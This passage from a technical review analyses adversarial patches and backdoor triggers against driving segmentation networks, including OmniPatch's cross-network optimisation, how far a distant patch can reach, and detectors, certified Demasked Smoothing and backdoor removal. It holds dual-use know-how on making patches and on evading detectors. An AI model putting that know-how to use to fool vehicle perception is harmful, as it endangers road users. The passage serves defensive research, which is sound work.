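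Shekhar and colleagues optimised a patch for each of their seven driving networks and tried it on the other six. No patch lowered another network's mIoU by more than 0.003 compared with random noise. The patch for PIDNet-L, for example, had almost no effect on PIDNet-M and PIDNet-S, smaller versions of the same design. A patch evidently exploits weights specific to the network it was optimised for, even when another network has nearly the same architecture. The set included only one transformer, so the study can't show whether transformers share a weakness.

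*OmniPatch*, from March 2026, presents a patch trained on two networks at once, the transformer SegFormer and the convolutional PIDNet-S. Its creators first look for the class that SegFormer is least certain about, which on Cityscapes is "pole", and place the patch among the most uncertain pixels in and around it. For the first ten passes of training, they optimise the patch against SegFormer alone. For the next ten, they use both networks and add a term that rewards agreement between the two gradients,

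$$-\cos\big(\nabla_\delta L_{\text{SegFormer}},\, \nabla_\delta L_{\text{PIDNet-S}}\big),$$

so that a change to the patch $\delta$ which helps against one network doesn't undo progress against the other. Other terms draw SegFormer's attention to the patch, break up the boundaries between regions and keep the pattern smooth.

The patch is 200 pixels square, or 1.9 per cent of the image. The table gives the whole-image mIoU.

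| Network | Role | Random patch | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | Used in training | 0.743 | 0.678 |
| PIDNet-S | Used in training | 0.865 | 0.730 |
| PIDNet-M | Unseen | 0.862 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | Unseen | 0.900 | 0.753 |
| BiSeNetV1 | Unseen | 0.706 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNetV2 | Unseen | 0.685 | 0.604 |

On the four unseen networks, the patch lowered mIoU by 9 to 16 per cent relative to a random patch. This is a far larger drop than Shekhar and colleagues' patches caused on networks they weren't made for. However, all four networks are convolutional, and two are larger versions of PIDNet-S. The experiment shows that a patch made on a mixed pair can transfer to other convolutional networks, but it doesn't test whether the patch would fool an unseen transformer.

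Placement explains much of the success. PIDNet-L's mIoU was 0.855 with the patch in the centre of the image and 0.753 with it on the uncertain region. Some of that difference may come from what the patch covers. Poles are thin and rare, but they count as much towards mIoU as road does. If hiding them lowers the IoU for that class by 0.57, the average over 19 classes falls by 0.03. The control should therefore be a random patch in the same place. But for four of the five convolutional networks, the random-patch scores are almost identical to those of Shekhar and colleagues, who put their patch in the centre, so the random patch here was probably in the centre too.

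*OmniPatch* does not measure damage away from the patch, and the caption to its example images describes the errors as centred on the patch in all models, including SegFormer. The training may encourage this. In the second half of training, the loss gives more weight to pixels whose predictions the patch already changes strongly, which are probably the ones near it. The Pisa group's loss instead favoured pixels that were still correct. The first half of OmniPatch's training is supposed to favour correct pixels too, but with the published settings the formula gives them a weight of 0.3 and the mislabelled ones 0.7. The small drop on SegFormer is therefore weak evidence of how far attention could spread the effect of a patch designed to act at a distance.

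### The reach a network has and the reach it uses

A pixel can resist the patch even when the patch is inside its receptive field. UPerNet's head contains the same kind of pyramid pooling as PSPNet, so its theoretical receptive field covers the whole image with any backbone. Yet the corner patch had little control over the version with ConvNeXt and almost complete control over the one with DeiT. Yuan and colleagues mapped which input pixels most affected the label at the centre of the image. Those pixels covered a small area for ConvNeXt, a moderate area for Swin and nearly the whole image for ViT.

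Training creates part of this sensitivity. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated the greatest factor by which an attention layer's query and key weights can amplify a change in a token. In the first layer, this factor was 0.8 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B. Training changes how strongly one token can alter the scores, while the receptive field stays the same size because all the tokens are connected from the start. The poisoned versions of DeepLabV3 also suggest that training matters, since different training data gave the same architecture very different responses to a distant trigger. Zhang and colleagues add that global attention can make a small trigger harder to learn, because its signal may get lost among the many tokens.

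A patch therefore seems able to affect distant predictions only if the network connects the two locations and its learned weights make that connection strong. It's less clear whether the network must also have learned to rely on distant pixels in ordinary scenes. Training might leave it sensitive to extreme patterns that never occur in a clean street image. Its prediction for one side of the street could then be unaffected by the other side in normal use, but still change when a patch is placed there.

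Researchers could test whether a distant patch works simply because the architecture connects distant pixels, or whether the network must also learn to rely on distant context. They could train copies of one transformer with the same head, starting weights and number of training steps. In half of the copies, a mask would stop tokens from attending beyond a fixed distance. The mask adds no weights, but that distance has to be short, because twelve layers that each reach 50 pixels can together reach 600. Half of each group would train on ordinary scenes, and the other half on scenes whose distant parts come from unrelated images, so that distant pixels don't help to predict a label. The researchers would then attack all the copies with patches of the same size at the same distances from the target. If the unmasked copies were equally vulnerable after both kinds of training, the connection alone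 would be enough. If only the unmasked copies trained on ordinary scenes could be fooled from afar, the learned reliance would be the cause.

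## Whether the reported distances and success rates can be compared

The main results behind the three views can all be right, even though they seem to conflict, because the attackers controlled different amounts of the image and the researchers measured distance and success differently. Noise at least 150 pixels from the traffic made PSANet give 47 per cent of the traffic's pixels the label the attacker wanted. A trigger 120 to 150 pixels from the nearest car made a poisoned DeepLabV3 relabel 91 per cent of car pixels. The poster in Pisa did not change the labels in distant parts of the image.

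The table compares three distance tests with the untargeted patches of Rossolini and colleagues, who didn't vary the distance. Some entries are estimates, explained below.

| | Nakka and Salzmann | *IPatch* | Rossolini and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | All static pixels beyond a set distance | One patch | One or two patches | One trigger |
| Share of image | Roughly 16% at 150 pixels | Under 4% | Up to 9% | 0.6% |
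| Distance runs from | Every changed pixel to the nearest traffic | Patch to the image centre, where the target is | Not measured | Trigger's centre to the nearest car pixel |
| Largest distance | 150 pixels | About 240 pixels | None | 150 pixels |
| Success | Share of traffic pixels given the wanted label | Share of images where 80% of the target takes the wanted class | Drop in mIoU outside the patch | Share of car pixels labelled road |
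| Made for | One image | One image | Many images | Many images, on a poisoned model |
| Pixel values | Noise capped at half the colour range; clipping not stated | Not clipped | Valid | Valid |

### What 150 pixels means

The two main distance tables, for noise and for triggers, go no further than 150 pixels, which is 15 per cent of the width of a 512×1,024 image and 29 per cent of its height. A poster near the left edge can be more than 800 pixels from a car near the right edge, and even a poster in the centre is 512 pixels from either side. The tables therefore don't cover effects on the far side of the street.

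The two papers also measure distance from different points. Lan and colleagues measure from the trigger's centre, but a trigger 55 pixels wide extends 27 pixels to each side and about 38 towards each corner. In their furthest band, 120 to 150 pixels, the gap between the trigger's edge and the nearest car is therefore about 82 to 123 pixels. Nakka and Salzmann keep every altered pixel at least the stated distance away, so the fairest match for that band is their 100-pixel column, where the noise succeeded on 65 per cent of traffic pixels on PSANet. Nakka and Salzmann cut off the bottom 62 rows of each image, which show the camera car, and stretched the remaining 450 rows back to 512, so a vertical gap of 150 pixels in their images would be about 132 pixels in an uncropped one.

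*IPatch* needs a larger correction, because its images are only 360×480 pixels and its patch is 80 pixels wide. It reports a strong effect up to about 62 per cent of the distance from the image centre towards the bottom right. If that distance ends where the patch just fits into the corner, it is about 244 pixels from centre to centre, and 62 per cent of it is about 151. Subtracting half the patch and half the 20-pixel target, both horizontally and vertically, leaves a gap of about 83 pixels, or 14 per cent of the image's diagonal. If the distance runs to the corner itself, the gap is 19 per cent. By the same measure, the noise reached 13 per cent and the trigger at most 11. Relative to image size, *IPatch* therefore stayed strong over a gap only slightly larger than the others, and it used pixel values that a real image may not be able to hold.

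Dividing a distance by the image size shows how much of the scene an attack crosses, but a convolutional filter spans a fixed number of cells regardless of image size. Rossolini and colleagues used Cityscapes at 1,024×2,048 pixels, twice the width and height used in the noise and trigger studies. The same gap in the same street therefore spans twice as many pixels, which makes it harder for an attack to cross when the network has a limited receptive field. This may partly explain why the effects of their patches look more local, although a patch that fills the same share of the larger image also has four times as many pixels.

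### How much of the image the attacker controls

In the noise experiment, the area open to the attacker shrank as the minimum distance grew. The noise on FCN also gives a rough estimate of how large that area was. When the attacker could alter all static pixels, about 86 per cent of the image, the noise had an $\ell_2$ size of 50.9, compared with 22.2 at a minimum distance of 150 pixels. If the typical change per pixel was the same, the area is proportional to the square of the noise's size:

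$$86\% \times \left(\frac{22.2}{50.9}\right)^2 \approx 16\%.$$

The same calculation gives 62 per cent of the image at 50 pixels and 37 per cent at 100. Even in the furthest test, the attacker would have controlled about 86,000 pixels, compared with 3,025 for the Hello Kitty trigger.

The noise therefore succeeded more often than a single small patch probably would at the same distance. A researcher could separate the effect of distance from the effect of the shrinking area by giving the attacker the same number of pixels at each distance, for example by choosing static tiles at random beyond the limit.

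In a backdoor attack, the share of training images that are poisoned changes the results just as much. With the same network and the trigger in the furthest band each time, the baseline attack of Lan and colleagues succeeded on 24 per cent of car pixels after 1 per cent poisoning, 55 per cent after 5 per cent and 74 per cent after 15 per cent. A success rate at 150 pixels is therefore little guide to how far away a trigger can affect a network's predictions unless the poisoning rate is also known.

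### What counts as a success

If a patch gives the wanted class to 79 per cent of its target in every image, its success rate is 79 per cent when measured by counting pixels. *IPatch* counts an image as a success only if at least 80 per cent of the target has the wanted class, so by its rule the rate would be zero, and one more percentage point in every image would raise it to 100. The size of the target matters too. Mirsky's square holds 400 pixels, whereas the traffic in the noise experiment covers about 73,000 in a typical image. Nakka and Salzmann also stop each attack once 90 per cent of the traffic has the wanted label, so scores of 90 per cent on two networks don't show that they are equally vulnerable.

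Mean IoU can't be converted into either kind of success rate, because a rare class counts as much towards it as a common one. Rossolini and colleagues also left out the pixels under the patch when they scored Cityscapes images, but scored the whole image, including the billboard, in the CARLA simulator. Comparing the patch with the random pattern on the same billboard partly corrects for this.

The universal patch of Nakka and Salzmann has the same problem, since their score counts every label in the image, including those under the patch and right beside it. If the patch covers a share $a$ of the image and a share $c$ of all labels changes, the share that changes outside the patch is at least

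$$\frac{c-a}{1-a}.$$

For the largest patch on FCN, $a$ is 9 per cent and $c$ is 18 per cent, so as little as 10 per cent of the area outside the patch may have changed. On PSANet the correction is too small to matter.

These totals also give a minimum for how far the errors reach, found by packing the changed labels as tightly as possible into the patch and then the space around it. On FCN, the errors from the largest patch could all fit within about 45 pixels of its edge. On PSANet, a patch covering only 1 per cent of the image changed 37 per cent of the labels, so some errors must be at least about 200 pixels from the patch. For the 2.3 per cent patch, the minimum is more than 250 pixels, a quarter of the image's width.

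The success rates are averages, so the minimum holds for at least some images, but not necessarily all. Even so, the universal patch reached farther on PSANet than any distance tested in either table, and its perturbed region was much smaller than the noise's. The attacker in that experiment accepted any wrong label, which is easier than making the network label a car as road. The U-Net that Nakka and Salzmann trained was nearly as vulnerable. A 1 per cent patch changed 26 per cent of its labels, which requires a reach of about 160 pixels.

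### Pixels and metres

A gap in the image also depends on where the camera is. In a simple camera model, two points $X$ metres apart, side by side at a distance of $Z$ metres from the camera, appear

$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

pixels apart, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Take $f = 1{,}000$ and a poster 1 metre wide, with its nearest edge 4 metres from a parked car and both 20 metres ahead. The gap is 200 pixels and the poster is 50 pixels wide. From 40 metres away, these shrink to 100 and 25 pixels, and from 10 metres they grow to 400 and 100.

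As the camera approaches, the gap and the poster grow in proportion in the image, so the gap is always four poster widths. The trigger tests varied the gap while keeping the trigger the same size, which is like sliding the poster along the wall while the camera stands still, so their results don't predict what happens as a car drives towards the poster.

Depth makes the comparison harder still. Suppose the poster and the car are both 3 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, with the poster 20 metres ahead and the car 40 metres ahead. They appear 150 and 75 pixels from the centre of the image, so they are 75 pixels apart in the image but 20 metres apart in reality. If both were 20 metres ahead, a 75-pixel gap would mean they were only 1.5 metres apart.

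The pixel distances in Lan and colleagues' digital test can be roughly converted to real ones using their printed trigger, a sheet 841 millimetres wide. When the sheet appears 55 pixels wide, as in training, each pixel spans about 15 millimetres at that depth. The furthest distance in the test, 150 pixels, then corresponds to about 2.3 metres between the middle of the sheet and a car beside it. That would be enough for a sign on the pavement next to a parked car, but not for one across the street, unless the sheet were much larger or the car much further from the camera.

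As with the Pisa poster, "distance" in tests of patches as physical objects often means the distance from the camera to the patch, not from the patch to the errors. The printed patches in *DOEPatch* (2023), designed to fool object detectors, became weaker at 5 to 7 metres from the camera and had no effect at 8 to 10 metres, where they looked smaller and blurrier. In simulated tests in *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021), training over a wider range of camera distances made patches work at more sizes. The average for the top five patches rose from 0.31 with training at one distance, nominally 7 metres, to 0.67 with training at 4 to 10 metres. Patches that looked larger still did better, even within the training range.

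### What a full sweep of positions looks like

Most of these studies tried only a few positions or drew them at random. For image classifiers, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, designed a far more systematic test, which they call PatchMap. They took ten published patches and moved each across 224×224-pixel photographs in steps of two pixels, on a grid of 112×112 = 12,544 positions. They used three sizes, 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide, which cover about 5, 1.2 and 0.2 per cent of the image. (The paper gives the smallest as 2 per cent.) For each position $(k,\ell)$, they define the success rate as

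$$\mathrm{ASR}(k,\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tilde{y}_{i,k,\ell} \neq \hat{y}_i\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of images that the classifier labels correctly without a patch, $\hat{y}_i$ is the label for image $i$ without the patch, and $\tilde{y}_{i,k,\ell}$ is the label with it. The bracket is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they don't. The result is a map of the positions where a patch works best.

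The full design, with 50,000 images, would need about 19 billion predictions. Kimhi and colleagues report running about 110 million and say they left out positions where the patch would extend beyond the frame. Leaving those out would remove only about a fifth of the total, so the first version must cover a small sample of the design, though they call it exhaustive.

In Kimhi and colleagues' results, the success rate depends heavily on how the attacker chooses the patch's position. On the classifier ResNet-50, the largest version of a patch targeting the class "electric guitar" succeeded on 32 per cent of images at random positions and 27 per cent at the best of four preset positions. When an image counted as fooled if any position worked, the figure rose to 94 per cent, and even the 10-pixel version reached 71 per cent. With thousands of attempts per image, some of these successes may involve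 images that the classifier was already close to getting wrong. Moving a random pattern across the same grid would have shown how many.

They also tried to predict good positions without querying the classifier under attack. They used a segmentation network, DeepLabv3+, to mark the object in each photograph, then put the patch where it covered as much of the object as possible. This raised the guitar patch's success rate from 32 to 36 per cent, though some of the gain may come from hiding part of the object. A classifier gives one label for the whole image, so PatchMap can't show how far an error lies from the patch.

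A segmentation version could measure that. Yuan and colleagues compared patches in the corners, in the centre and at random positions, but reported one score for the whole label map each time. A researcher could instead record which pixels changed label for each patch position, and how far each one was from the patch's edge. Plotting the fraction of pixels that changed at each distance would show how far the patch's effect reaches. Repeating the test with a random pattern of the same size at the same positions would give a second curve to subtract from the first.

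Such a test wouldn't need a fine grid. Steps of 32 pixels in a 512×1,024 image give 16×32 = 512 positions. Testing both patterns at each position on the 500 Cityscapes validation images would take 512,000 predictions, less than half a per cent of the number in PatchMap, though each image has about ten times as many pixels. Finding a patch that works equally well everywhere would be harder, since Nakka and Salzmann found training over all positions unstable. Re-optimising the patch at a few dozen positions would show whether a low score comes from the position or from a patch that doesn't suit it.

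## Whether defences work when the patch and the error are far apart

If a patch affects only its surroundings, a defence that finds the patch also finds most of the errors. But if a poster on one side of the street makes a network label a car on the other side as road, finding either the poster or the wrong label doesn't reveal the other. Defences therefore have three separate tasks: finding the patch, finding the mislabelled pixels, and guaranteeing that labels stay the same wherever the patch lies. Hardening the network, as SegGuard and the cap on attention do, reduces the damage but does none of the three.

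### Comparing overlapping crops

Xiao and colleagues proposed an early check for attacked images in segmentation. The defender cuts two overlapping squares out of the image, each 512 pixels wide, with a shift of 32 to 64 pixels between them. The defender runs the network on both and measures how well the labels agree where the squares overlap. The labels mostly agree on a clean image but tend to disagree on an attacked one, because the attacker optimised the noise for the full image and cropping weakens it. The defender averages the agreement over several random pairs and flags the image if the average falls below a threshold learned from clean images.

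Xiao and colleagues tested this on attacks that turned the whole label map into a picture of Hello Kitty or a single colour. They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With five or more pairs of crops, the check scored about 1.00 on Cityscapes. It scored about the same when the attacker knew of the check and also optimised the image to fool random crops. A simpler check, comparing labels before and after blurring the image, fell to zero in several of those tests.

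The crop check did much worse when Nakka and Salzmann tried it on attacks that alter only part of the scene. They used 50 random crops, each 256 pixels wide. When the attacker altered static pixels to relabel the traffic, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61, not much better than guessing. Nakka and Salzmann suggest that a local attack leaves the agreement between crops close to its usual level. That makes sense when few labels are wrong, since most overlaps then contain no errors. But their universal patch changed 60 per cent of the labels on PSANet, and the AUROC was still only 0.65.

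Distance is another possible explanation. Suppose a patch lies 300 pixels to the left of a car and the crops are 256 pixels wide. No crop can contain both, so the network labels the car correctly in every crop that includes it. The labels agree across crops and the image passes the check, even though the network labels the car as road when it processes the whole image. Comparing each crop's labels with those of the full image would expose this attack, but Xiao and colleagues' algorithm compares crops only with each other. That comparison might also flag clean images, because crops lack some of the context that the network normally uses.

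### Looking for unusual features

Nakka and Salzmann built a detector that can find which pixels are mislabelled. In an indirect attack, the car's pixels keep their original colours, so the image doesn't show which labels are wrong. But the network's internal features at the car's position change, and the detector measures how far they lie from the normal range of every class.

The defender first runs the network on training images. For each class $c$, this gives the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ at a given layer, and for all classes together a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features usually vary. A position with features $x$ then gets the score

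$$\max_c\;\big[-(x-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu_c)\big].$$

The product inside the brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the usual variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and each is 5 away from the class mean. The first adds 25 to the squared distance and the second only 0.25. Taking the maximum selects the nearest class. A score near zero therefore means the features look typical of some class, and a very negative score means they fit none.

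Each position gets one such score per layer. A logistic regression, trained on examples of fooled and unfooled pixels, combines these scores to predict whether the pixel at that position has been fooled. To classify the whole image, Nakka and Salzmann add up the scores over all positions and train a second regression on the totals.

The table shows the range of AUROC over four networks (FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet) on Cityscapes. The crop check has no pixel-level score because it gives only one result per image.

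| Attack | Crop check, image | Mahalanobis, image | Mahalanobis, pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise everywhere, to fool the whole image | 0.89–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Universal patch, to fool the whole image | 0.65–0.71 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Noise on all static pixels, to fool traffic | 0.57–0.61 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.87–0.92 |
| Noise on a few static tiles, to fool traffic | 0.50–0.59 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.82–0.94 |

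The result for the universal patch on PSANet is the most informative about distance, because many of the errors must be far from the patch. The detector's pixel-level AUROC was 0.98, so it must have recognised most of the distant errors too.

A high pixel-level AUROC can still mean many false alarms. With the tile attack on PSANet, the network mislabelled 10 per cent of pixels and the AUROC was 0.94. A detector with that score might catch 80 per cent of the mislabelled pixels while also flagging 10 per cent of the correctly labelled ones. Correct detections would cover 8 per cent of the image and false alarms 9 per cent. Nakka and Salzmann acknowledge that finding the fooled regions needs improvement.

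The score also fails to check whether the nearest class matches the predicted label. If an attack made the features at the car's position typical of road at every layer, the detector would not flag them. Nakka and Salzmann didn't design the attacks in the table to do this, but an attacker who knew about the detector could add a term to the loss that keeps the features close to some class.

### A detector fast enough for a car

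Rossolini and colleagues designed a detector to run on every frame of a driving video. It checks for the abnormally strong activations that patches tend to cause and flags images that probably contain a patch. It doesn't locate the patch or identify which labels are wrong.

The detector monitors the first layer where the network's parallel branches meet, since a patch might otherwise exploit an unmonitored branch. At each position in that layer, it takes the largest absolute activation across channels, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation found on 1,000 clean images. It adds up the values above the 99.9th percentile for clean images and flags the frame if the sum exceeds a threshold.

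On Cityscapes, the detection method perfectly separated clean images from patched ones for BiSeNet with all three patch sizes from the earlier tests, and larger patches got higher scores. It added little running time, while HyperNeuron, the method it was adapted from, made ICNet about 20 per cent slower and BiSeNet about 50 per cent slower.

They also attacked their own detector. Each update of the patch combined a step that increases the damage, weighted by $\beta$, with a step that lowers the activations, weighted by $1-\beta$. At a fixed threshold, the detector reliably caught only patches with $\beta$ of at least 0.8. Patches made with small $\beta$ escaped detection but did little more damage than a random pattern. Rossolini and colleagues conclude that more effective patches are easier to detect.

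This trade-off concerns damage to the whole label map. An attacker who wants to change the label of one distant car needs to do far less total damage, so such a patch might stay below the threshold. But it may also need extreme features to overcome dilution by pooling, which would make it easier to detect. Rossolini and colleagues' tests don't show which effect is stronger, because their defence-aware patches were untargeted.

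The printed poster in Pisa was harder to detect than the digital patches, because printing weakens the activations. Rossolini and colleagues lowered the threshold until the detector flagged 1 per cent of clean images. The detector then caught the poster in two of the later frames, when the car was close. When they covered the poster in white, the scores for those frames dropped well below the threshold, so the poster had caused the alarm. The detector missed most of the earlier frames, where the poster changed fewer labels, and also one frame in which the poster visibly affected several areas.

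### Guaranteeing labels wherever the patch lies

All three detectors could fail against an attack that their designers didn't foresee. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every possible patch up to a given size. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) presented Demasked Smoothing, which they believe is the first certified defence for segmentation. It works with any segmentation network and requires no retraining.

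The defender makes several copies of the image and hides a different part of each. An inpainting network fills in the hidden parts with plausible content, and the segmentation network then labels every pixel of each copy. The last step depends on the type of guarantee. In certified recovery, the defender chooses each pixel's label by a vote across the copies, to keep it correct despite the patch. In certified detection, the defender keeps the segmentation network's ordinary output and raises an alert for every pixel where a copy's label differs from it.

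To see how recovery works, suppose the defender divides an image into ten columns, each as wide as the largest patch the attacker can use. The defender makes five copies, each showing only two of the columns, and inpaints the rest. When the image is clean, the segmentation model labels a pixel in column 9 as car in all five copies. The attacker then places a patch across columns 3 and 4.

| Copy | Columns shown | Label on the clean image | Label with the patch |
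|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 6 | Car | Car |
| 2 | 2 and 7 | Car | Car |
| 3 | 3 and 8 | Car | Anything |
| 4 | 4 and 9 | Car | Anything |
| 5 | 5 and 10 | Car | Car |

Copies 1, 2 and 5 contain no part of the patch, so they are the same as before the attack. The network therefore gives them the same labels, and car wins by at least three votes to two. Moving the patch doesn't help the attacker, because a patch no wider than a column can touch at most two neighbouring columns and so influence at most two votes.

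More generally, if one patch can affect at most $T$ of the $K$ copies, a pixel on which all copies agree is safe whenever

$$K \ge 2T+1.$$

Even if $T$ votes change, at least $T+1$ remain. This holds whether the patch would have affected nearby or distant pixels in the unprotected network, because the argument doesn't depend on the patch's pattern, its distance from the pixel or the network's receptive field.

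Detection needs only one copy of the image in which the whole patch is hidden. Take an image ten pixels wide, a patch two pixels wide, and three copies that hide pixels 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10 respectively. Wherever the patch is, it lies entirely within one of these strips. For example, a patch on pixels 4 and 5 is inside the second. For a patch of width $W'$ and strips of width $W''$, Yatsura and colleagues prove that some strip always covers the patch if each strip starts $W''-W'+1$ pixels after the previous one.

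Now suppose a patch on the right changes the label of a car on the left to road. The copy that hides the patch looks the same as it would without the attack, and the car in it is still labelled car. That label differs from the network's output, so the defender raises an alert at the car. The alert shows where the label may be wrong, even if nobody has found the patch.

The same reasoning limits what an attacker can do to pixels outside the certified share. A changed label avoids an alert only if it matches the label in the copy that hides the patch. An attacker can get a distant car labelled as road without an alert only if the network already labels it that way when one strip of the clean image is inpainted. But the attacker can still cause alerts all over the scene, which might be enough to stop a car.

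### How much of an image the guarantee covers

Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K and on COCO-Stuff-10K, a set of everyday photographs with 171 classes. The last column of the table gives the average share of pixels that are both correctly labelled and certified.

| Guarantee | Dataset and network | mIoU without defence | mIoU with defence | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
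| Detection, 1% patch | ADE20K, BEiT-B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 63.6% |
| Detection, 1% patch | COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | 0.38 | 0.38 | 47.1% |
| Recovery, 0.5% patch | ADE20K, BEiT-B | 0.53 | 0.25 | 46.2% |
| Recovery, 0.5% patch | COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | 0.38 | 0.22 | 29.5% |

Recovery more than halves the mIoU on ADE20K because each copy shows only about a fifth of the real image. Detection leaves the label map unchanged, but it also raises alerts on images without a patch. The false-alert ratio, based on alerts on correctly labelled pixels in those images, was about 20 per cent.

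The network made little difference to the certified share. Under recovery on ADE20K, the share was 44.9 per cent for the convolutional PSPNet and 46.1 per cent for the transformer Swin. The quality of the inpainting mattered much more. In a test on 200 images with Swin, filling the hidden areas with black lowered the certified share under recovery from 47 to 19 per cent.

These shares make the protection look broader than it is, because large background areas contain many of the pixels. When Yatsura and colleagues averaged over classes, the certified and correct share of a class's area was 33 per cent under detection and 13 per cent under recovery. For classes that usually fill more than a fifth of the images they appear in, such as road and sky, the figures were 57 and 41 per cent. They also adapted an older defence designed for classifiers. The adapted version labelled nearly everything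 as wall and had an mIoU below 0.01, yet 28 per cent of pixels counted as certified and correct, because many scenes in ADE20K contain a lot of wall. Small objects are hard to protect with any method, since the patch may cover them. Neither dataset consists of driving scenes, so the results don't show how often the guarantee would cover a car in traffic.

The guarantee also depends on the size of the patch in the image, which grows as the camera approaches. In a 512×1,024 image, a square covering 1 per cent of the area is about 72 pixels wide, and one covering 0.5 per cent is about 51. With the camera from the earlier example (focal length 1,000 pixels), a square poster 1 metre wide exceeds the 1 per cent limit within about 14 metres of the camera and the 0.5 per cent limit within just under 20. The defender can assume a larger patch, but then fewer pixels qualify under recovery.

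The standard guarantee covers only one patch, so it may not hold against an attacker with two billboards, as in some of the Pisa tests. Recovery from $N$ patches needs at least $2NT+1$ copies, which is nine for two patches with column masks. Each copy then shows about a ninth of the image.

Allowing for two patches also matters when an attacker has only one. The shares in the table come from clean images, but a camera image may already contain a patch. Recovery can still certify a pixel in such an image, because if no single patch added to the current image can change the pixel's label, replacing the existing patch with the original scene can't change it either. To estimate how many pixels would pass this test, Yatsura and colleagues certified clean images against two patches. With patches of only 0.1 per cent each, 42 per cent of pixels on ADE20K were certified and correct, and the mIoU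 was 0.20.

Certification is also far too slow for driving video on similar hardware. Certifying the 2,000 ADE20K validation images took five graphics processors about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or roughly 11 and 18 seconds of processor time per image.

### Removing a backdoor

A defender can also try to repair a poisoned network before using it. Lan and colleagues tried two repairs on networks that responded to their Hello Kitty trigger. Fine-tuning trains the network further on clean images, here for 10 passes. Pruning removes some of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer. The table gives the percentage of car pixels that the network still labelled as road when the trigger was present. The rates without a defence match those for networks with 20 per cent of their training images poisoned.

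| Poisoning method | No defence | Fine-tuned on 1% of clean images | 5% | 10% | 30 channels pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (random placement) | 93 | 91 | 42 | 8 | 84 |
| Nearest Neighbor Injection | 95 | 95 | 59 | 55 | 94 |
| Pixel Random Labeling | 97 | 96 | 47 | 29 | 93 |

Fine-tuning on about 300 clean images, 10 per cent of the training set, nearly removed the baseline backdoor but left the other two partly working. These images contain no Hello Kitty, so the training loss doesn't directly penalise the backdoor. The backdoor weakens only because fine-tuning changes the weights it relies on, which may explain why 30 images had almost no effect.

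Pruning did little in any of the tests. One possible reason is that the trigger's influence has already reached the car's position by the last layer. If the features there look like those of ordinary road, the defender can't remove the channels involved without harming recognition of real road.

Placing triggers near cars during training produced the backdoor that best survived fine-tuning but worked worst at long range. Random labelling produced one that stayed effective at long range, but fine-tuning weakened it more. Among these backdoors, an attacker therefore has to choose between range and resistance to fine-tuning. The defence tests give one success rate per case and don't vary the distance, so fine-tuning might weaken the long-range effect more or less than these averages suggest.

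Abbasi and colleagues report that ConSeg, with its motorcycle trigger, got past fine-tuning and three methods for detecting poisoned inputs. This result is weaker evidence about defences in general, because many backdoor defences were designed for classifiers. Lan and colleagues say it is unclear how to adapt them to segmentation.

The patch detectors may not help much either. A trigger works through what the network learned in training, so it doesn't need the extreme activations that Rossolini and colleagues look for. The Mahalanobis detector is fitted to labelled training images of normal road. If the defender unknowingly uses the poisoned set, some of the examples labelled "road" will be cars next to a trigger.

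### Whether a patch certificate covers a poisoned model

The proofs behind Demasked Smoothing hold for any network, including a poisoned one, because they require only that identical inputs give identical labels. If the attacker adds only a trigger that fits within the assumed patch size, the trigger can't change the label of a pixel certified under recovery. But many triggers don't meet these conditions. The Hello Kitty trigger is 55 pixels wide, slightly too large for a guarantee against square patches covering 0.5 per cent of the image. The black line in Li and colleagues' attack runs across the whole top edge, so it would appear in every copy made with column masks and could change every vote.

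The defender also can't assume that a scene contains only one natural trigger. Two motorcycles in different parts of a street could influence four of the five votes. The defender would have to allow for the number and size of all the possible triggers without knowing which objects they are.

The certificate also compares the label with the one the same network would give without the patch, which may be wrong. Suppose a real motorcycle has already made a poisoned network label a rider as road. If adding a poster leaves that label unchanged, the certificate is valid even though the rider is missing from the label map. The certified shares that Yatsura and colleagues report come from networks without a known backdoor. Poisoning may make the network's labels differ more often between copies, so a defender would have to measure the share again on the network in use.
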